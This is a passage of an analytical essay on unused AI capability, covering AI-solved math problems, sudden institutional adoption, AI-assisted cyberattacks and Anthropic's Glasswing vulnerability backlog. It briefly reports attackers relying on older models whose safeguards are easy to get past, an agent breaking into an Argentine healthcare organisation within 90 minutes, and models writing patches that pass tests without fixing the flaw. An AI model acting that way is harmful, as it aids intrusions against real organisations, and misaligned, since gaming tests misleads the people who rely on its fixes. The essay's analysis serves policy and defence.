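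### New models or more effort

The mathematical results of 2026 make a good test case because either better models or better use of existing models could have produced them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people who relied heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved the most famous of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's internal Claude models.

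The number of solutions may have risen because the models improved, because people put more effort into each problem, or because they tried more problems. We can't separate these causes using only published successes. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that AI companies announce their successes but not their failures, and that nobody systematically compares models on the same problems. So we don't know when models first became able to prove these results.

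OpenAI's October release shows how much a model's apparent ability can depend on the number of problems it is given. Leech and colleagues report that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 results it published cover roughly 9% of them. Suppose an older model could have solved 2% of the same list, but people had tried it on only 100 of the problems. The public would see two solutions from the old model and 372 results from the new one. Many people would credit the new model with the whole increase, even though the old one could have solved 80.

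There is good evidence that newer models also matter. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that the October results came from an unreleased model and that almost all of them took one agent and one prompt. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. Elaborate scaffolding therefore can't explain most of the results, though OpenAI may have worked hard on the prompt.

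FrontierMath Erdős has the cleanest comparison, because five models tried the same 68 problems with the same budget. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the four older models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. That difference could easily be luck, but when Adamczewski and Bloom ran GPT-6 Astra on those two problems again, it succeeded in all ten of its attempts, each for less than $300. The older models failed in all eight of theirs, so on these two problems, at least, the difference came from the model.

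Effort mattered too. The conjecture that GPT-5.6 Sol proved in July had been open since the 1970s. It is that almost any network of points joined by lines has a set of loops that covers every line exactly twice. OpenAI prompted the model to use up to 64 agents in parallel and to work for at least eight hours before giving up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Howlett that most of the prompt was meant to make the model put in the effort. The same model later solved none of Bloom's 68 conjectures on a budget of $300 each, but Bloom had picked those for their difficulty, so 64 agents might not have solved them either.

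The proof in July was short and mostly combined methods that people had already tried. Sutherland suspects that a reputation for difficulty keeps experts and students away from some problems that have easy solutions. Bloom has seen something similar with Erdős's problems. Many of those that AI solved were obscure and forgotten, and the solutions were small changes to well-known techniques. Older models could probably have solved some of these if anyone had asked.

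Better models therefore probably explain most of the hardest results, and the number of problems people tried explains a good part of the total. These shares are guesses, because nobody has run the older models on the whole list.

### Rerunning the older models

A proper test would take problems that AI solved in 2026 and give them to models from 2025 and early 2026, both with the prompts and budgets that were usual then and with the best current ones. Suppose the results for 100 problems looked like this:

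| | Old prompts and budgets | Current prompts and budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 solved | 10 solved |
| New model | 12 solved | 40 solved |

The eight extra solutions in the top row would come from abilities that the old model already had but nobody had drawn out. The new model alone would add ten solutions. The other 20 of the 38 extra solutions would need both the new model and the current methods, so dividing them between the two would make no sense. Results like these seem fairly likely, because Davidson and colleagues found that many methods start to work only when models are large enough. For example, an old model might not be able to coordinate 64 agents.

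A rerun would also show how long each ability had gone unnoticed. If a model released in July 2025 could prove something that AI first proved in October 2026, nobody had drawn out that ability for 15 months. Old models suit this test well because their training ended before anyone published the solutions. The main practical obstacle is that companies withdraw old models from service.

A failed rerun would still give only a lower bound, because a model that fails with $300 per problem might succeed with $3,000. But even a limited test would be informative and fairly cheap. Trying one old model on all 372 of OpenAI's October problems, at $300 each, would cost about $112,000, roughly half the cost of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts.

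## What happens when a long gap closes suddenly

Unused AI capability can build up for years because nobody has drawn it out of the models or because somebody forbids its use. If the obstacle then disappears, many institutions may adopt AI at once, without the skills, rules and checks they would have developed by adopting it gradually.

Suppose a country bars its 500 hospitals from letting AI prescribe drugs. Models keep improving for ten years, but no hospital learns how they fail, no insurer works out what to charge to cover their mistakes, and no inspector learns what to look for. Then parliament lifts the ban. The best system has a fault that takes a year of use to find, such as overlooking allergies in old scanned notes. If all 500 hospitals start using it in the first year, the fault affects ten times as many patients as it would if 50 started first and the other 450 got a corrected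 version.

People discover many of the models' abilities through ordinary use, so mass adoption in a new field would also reveal within months what models can do there, including things officials would have wanted to know beforehand.

### What could remove the obstacle

A crisis can suddenly make further delay harmful. If a cyberattack wipes out a benefits office's records, managers who have refused AI for years may have to choose between an untested model and no service. Officials also tend to suspend inconvenient rules in a crisis. When they change rules in calmer times, they can choose the date and admit institutions a few at a time.

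A rival's success usually closes the gap more slowly, because competitors have to hear about it and believe it. If one insurer halves the cost of settling a claim, the others will probably copy it within a few years, but courts and state schools have few rivals to copy.

A fall in the cost of integration could affect most of the economy at once. The jump in output that Aschenbrenner describes would begin this way, with AI workers that companies could use without reorganizing. This trigger may be the hardest to prepare for, since nobody knows which model will be good enough until people try it.

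Removing one obstacle has a sudden effect only if it was the last one. A hospital that gets permission to use AI but still keeps its records on paper will take years to benefit.

### The adoption model with a sudden jump

In the simple adoption model, the gap settles at about 17 doublings if capability grows by 1.7 doublings a year and people close a tenth of the gap each year (*k* = 0.1).

Now suppose a trigger raises *k* from 0.1 to 1. The gap starts to fall towards its new level of 1.7 doublings, and after *t* years it is

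*G* = 1.7 + 15.4e^(−*t*).

Half of the excess is gone in about eight months (ln 2, or 0.69 years).

| Years after the jump | Gap (doublings) | Growth in use over the past year (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.1 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 11.5 |
| 2 | 3.8 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

In the first year, people take up as much new capability as they did in almost seven years before the jump. An economy where *k* had always been 1 would end up with the same small gap, but its institutions would never have had to absorb more than 1.7 doublings in a year.

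Real organisations may not be able to change that fast. If they can absorb at most four doublings a year, the gap takes almost six years, rather than just under two, to fall to four doublings. Limits on hiring and training would therefore make a sudden catch-up safer, unless institutions responded by skipping the training.

### Telehealth in spring 2020

American doctors could have seen patients by video long before the COVID-19 pandemic, but Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, rarely paid for it. Medicare usually required the patient to live in a rural area and travel to a clinic to take the call. In March 2020 the government lifted these limits and let doctors use ordinary video apps. Many states also relaxed licensing rules for out-of-state doctors.

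The US health department found that remote visits made up 0.1% of Medicare's primary care visits in February 2020 and 43.5% in April. In 2020 as a whole, Medicare patients had about 52.7 million remote visits, compared with 840,000 in 2019. The April share exaggerates the change somewhat, because people were avoiding clinics and total visits had dropped. The share fell once clinics reopened.

Telehealth shows that *k* can jump within weeks when a rule is the last obstacle. Patients already had phones, and doctors already knew how to ask about symptoms. Telehealth comes close to passing the four tests for an unexploited capability, since it mostly needed a change in payment rules. Medicare had reason to be cautious, because easier appointments might lead to more of them and to higher spending.

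The sudden move to video visits is weaker evidence about the dangers of haste. The department's inspector general later looked for suspicious billing in the first year of the pandemic and identified 1,714 high-risk providers out of about 742,000. The inspectors counted only extreme cases, so the true number was probably higher, but this was hardly a disaster. A video call also leaves the diagnosis to the same licensed doctor. An AI system that made the diagnosis would change much more, and it would lack the unwritten checks that doctors apply.

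### American horses

Conffab's *Horses* (2025) quotes an essay that uses horses to explain how steady progress can have sudden effects. According to the essay, engines improved by about 20% a decade for 200 years with no effect on horses for the first 120, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. The 90% looks too high, since farm censuses counted about 19 million horses and mules in 1930 and fewer than 8 million in 1950, a fall of about 60%. Still, farmers replaced most of their working animals within two decades.

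An engine that improves 20% a decade takes about 38 years to become twice as good. AI could go from half as good as a worker to equally good much faster.

Horses are a poor precedent for the closing of an overhang, because farmers had no usable replacement for most of those two centuries. The sudden change came when machines became good and cheap enough, not when an institution stopped resisting them. It was also slower than the shift to telehealth. A fall of 60% in twenty years is between 4 and 5% a year, so many farmers could stop breeding horses and let the old ones die.

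A jump in AI use could happen because institutions have started using capabilities they had long left unused, or because models have only just become good enough. In the second case, institutions had no long period in which to practise with capable models, and blaming them for the rush would be unfair.

### Attackers who adopt first

In computer security, attackers are already catching up faster than defenders. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were using software that security testers designed to check their own defences, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the best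 known of these tools, Artex.

The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. An agent can try every way into a network, learn from each failure and continue all night. Its activity is also conspicuous, so defenders who are watching can usually spot it, at least until someone builds a stealthier version.

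The attackers didn't need the newest models either. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, without explaining how to look for one. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database queries. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that many such groups use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Scaffolding makes these models dangerous, so the attackers are partly drawing out abilities the models already had.

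It is unclear how much harm all this has done. A marked rise from a low base can still be a small share of all attacks. As of 3 November, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws software makers were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). By December some security companies were turning clients away because they had no capacity, though not everyone in the industry agrees about the strain (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

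The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks exposed an older gap, since organisations knew how to fix these weaknesses but had not done so, often because nobody had yet exploited them. The NCSC had correctly forecast, in an earlier assessment of AI and cyber threats, that by 2027 AI would increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes, but many systems remained unfixed.

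### Why defenders are slower

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained the imbalance in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), which opens with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. As Martin (2026) summarises the rest of the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, an attacker's agent gets a clear signal of success, because it either gets in or doesn't, and the attacker loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. A defender's agent has no such clear signal, and it works on live systems, where a bad firewall rule can stop the business as effectively as an attack would, so someone has to weigh each action and answer for it.

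The difference fits the earlier condition for when a model saves money, *p* × *h* > *c* + *v*. An attacker's checking cost *v* is close to zero, so even a model that usually fails is worth running. A defender may lose money even with a better model, because an expert must approve every action.

RUSI, a British defence think tank, notes that automated hacking tools such as Metasploit caused similar alarm in the 2000s, but defenders adopted them too, and they became a normal part of security testing. RUSI argues that automation often does the most damage before defenders adapt. Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that also clears away the undergrowth. Both comparisons suggest that the problem is temporary, but defenders in the 2000s had years to learn one generation of tools, while today's models change every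 few months.

### More flaws found than fixed

Defenders have moved quickly to find flaws with AI, but they have had trouble fixing them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives security researchers and partner companies access to its strongest models to find flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports how far the findings had progressed by 2 November.

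| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Total that Anthropic reports | 37,966 |
| Listed in its public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

The counts come from VulnCheck, a security company and persistent critic of the project. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that in the eight weeks before that date, Anthropic's total grew by 11,813 and the number of fixes by 15.

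At that pace, maintainers would need about 50 years to deal with the flaws already reported to them. This is so slow that the ledger is probably missing many fixes. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice as many as the ledger marks as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the ledger also covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. There is a gap between finding and fixing flaws, but nobody outside these companies can say how wide it is.

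Checking candidate flaws is one bottleneck. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that by October its staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. The company has since begun sending unchecked reports to maintainers who ask for them, which shifts the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, examined 34 such reports. Nineteen were not security flaws, and six were minor ones.

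AI hasn't removed the repair bottleneck either. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious flaws under various conditions. The models rarely repaired a flaw completely. They often blocked one route to it and left others open, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Newer models may do better, but a faulty patch that everyone trusts could be worse than a flaw that people know is unrepaired.

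The backlog seems to have done little direct damage so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws. But the backlog shows that when one stage of a job catches up, a new overhang can form at the next stage, where people still work at the old speed.

### Forethought's case for starting early

*The AI Adoption Gap*, a 2025 paper from the research organisation Forethought, makes the general case against waiting. It argues that the US federal government is falling behind private companies in using AI. If the gap keeps growing, officials may be unable to oversee organisations with far better tools, or to respond to AI risks that threaten humanity's survival. A crisis or a sudden change of priorities could then push the government to adopt advanced AI in a hurry.

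Forethought warns that hasty adoption could let outsiders manipulate the government through its own systems, put unsafe AI into important roles, or speed up an arms race. It argues that steady adoption now makes a rush later less likely. It also wants people outside government to prepare both for a government too weak to do its job and for one that adopts AI late and all at once.

Telehealth supports part of this argument, because it shows how readily officials drop long-standing restrictions in an emergency. But the argument also depends on institutions that adopted AI gradually behaving more sensibly in a crisis than newcomers, which is plausible but largely untested. An agency that has used AI for years to summarise documents might be overconfident about using it to allocate medical supplies.

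Federal adoption of AI has also sped up since Forethought wrote, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), but a handful of large agencies account for most of the use. A small agency with no AI experience could therefore still face the rush that Forethought describes.

A rushed programme imposed from above can apparently lower *k* as well as raise it. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in 2025, promised to modernise federal technology. Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE may have made AI harder for agencies to adopt by presenting it as a way to cut staff. People who expect a tool to replace them have little reason to help it work.

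### What delay protects

Institutions that wait avoid early adopters' mistakes. Hospitals that had not yet bought Epic's sepsis tool did not have to deal with its false alarms. Waiting also keeps experienced staff who can do the work by hand if a system fails, and gives researchers and lawmakers time to catch up.

Gradual adoption also limits shared failures. Suppose 100 agencies each use a different system with a 1% chance of failing badly in a given year. On average, one agency fails each year, and the others can help. If all 100 use the same model and it has a 1% chance of failing everywhere at once, the average is still one failure a year, but there is now a 1% chance each year that every agency fails together. A rush to adopt makes this more likely, because late adopters will tend to buy whichever system leads the market at the time.

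A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* should have said more about the downsides of its proposals, including the risk of a government coming to depend on AI. The criticism is fair, because an agency that has let its experienced staff go can't easily switch off its AI system, even if it finds something seriously wrong.

However, each additional year of waiting brings less benefit. Suppose a tool has 16 hidden faults, and users elsewhere find and fix half of the remaining ones each year. An institution that waits two years avoids 12 faults. Waiting another two years avoids only three more, and the institution goes without the tool's benefits for all four years. Users also find the faults only if they use the tool for similar work. If every hospital waits for the others, the first year of use is just as dangerous whenever it comes.

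Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may lock in measures that don't work if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait for proof. Delay can help if someone uses the time to collect evidence. A ban without trials delays the decision without producing that evidence, while the gap keeps growing.

An institution that delays adopting AI avoids the risks of using it but is still exposed to attackers who use it, so the case for waiting is much stronger for prescribing drugs than for network security.

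### Preparing for a fast catch-up

Chismon advises organisations to start by using AI for low-risk work, such as summarising reports of new threats for human analysts. The NCSC suggests judging any automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A bad summary misleads one analyst, who can read the original, whereas an agent that changes firewall rules across a company can cut off thousands of people, and nobody may be able to predict which ones.

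By using AI for easy work, an institution learns how to buy it, connect it to its records and notice when it is wrong. The institution learns much less about rare failures in dangerous work. To learn about those, a hospital could have a model recommend treatments without showing the recommendations to doctors, then compare them with what the doctors did and how the patients fared. This would cost money and could take years, but it would add almost no risk for patients.

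Forethought also recommends hiring technical staff, simplifying the purchase of AI products and modernising old data systems, which would make the government better prepared to adopt AI before any crisis. These steps would be useful even without a rush to adopt AI, so they are easier to justify than its proposed emergency teams of outside AI experts. Such a team could help an agency avoid obvious blunders, but it may arrive too late if officials have to arrange its security clearances, contracts and access to records during the emergency.

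Public tracking of unused AI capabilities would help officials anticipate a rush to adopt them. Brookings drew partly on federal inventories of AI uses, which don't include uses that agencies could adopt but haven't. The inventories would be more useful if agencies also listed tasks on which they had tested AI successfully but still did not use it, with the reason. If forty agencies cited the same privacy rule, officials would know that changing it could lead all forty to start using AI for those tasks at once. Agencies would have to keep some entries secret, since a public list of weak defences would mostly help attackers.

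Officials could then decide how fast to let institutions start using AI. A regulator that lifts a ban on AI prescribing can let 50 hospitals start in the first year and the other 450 after inspectors have seen what went wrong. In a pandemic or a war, it might have to let all 500 start at once.
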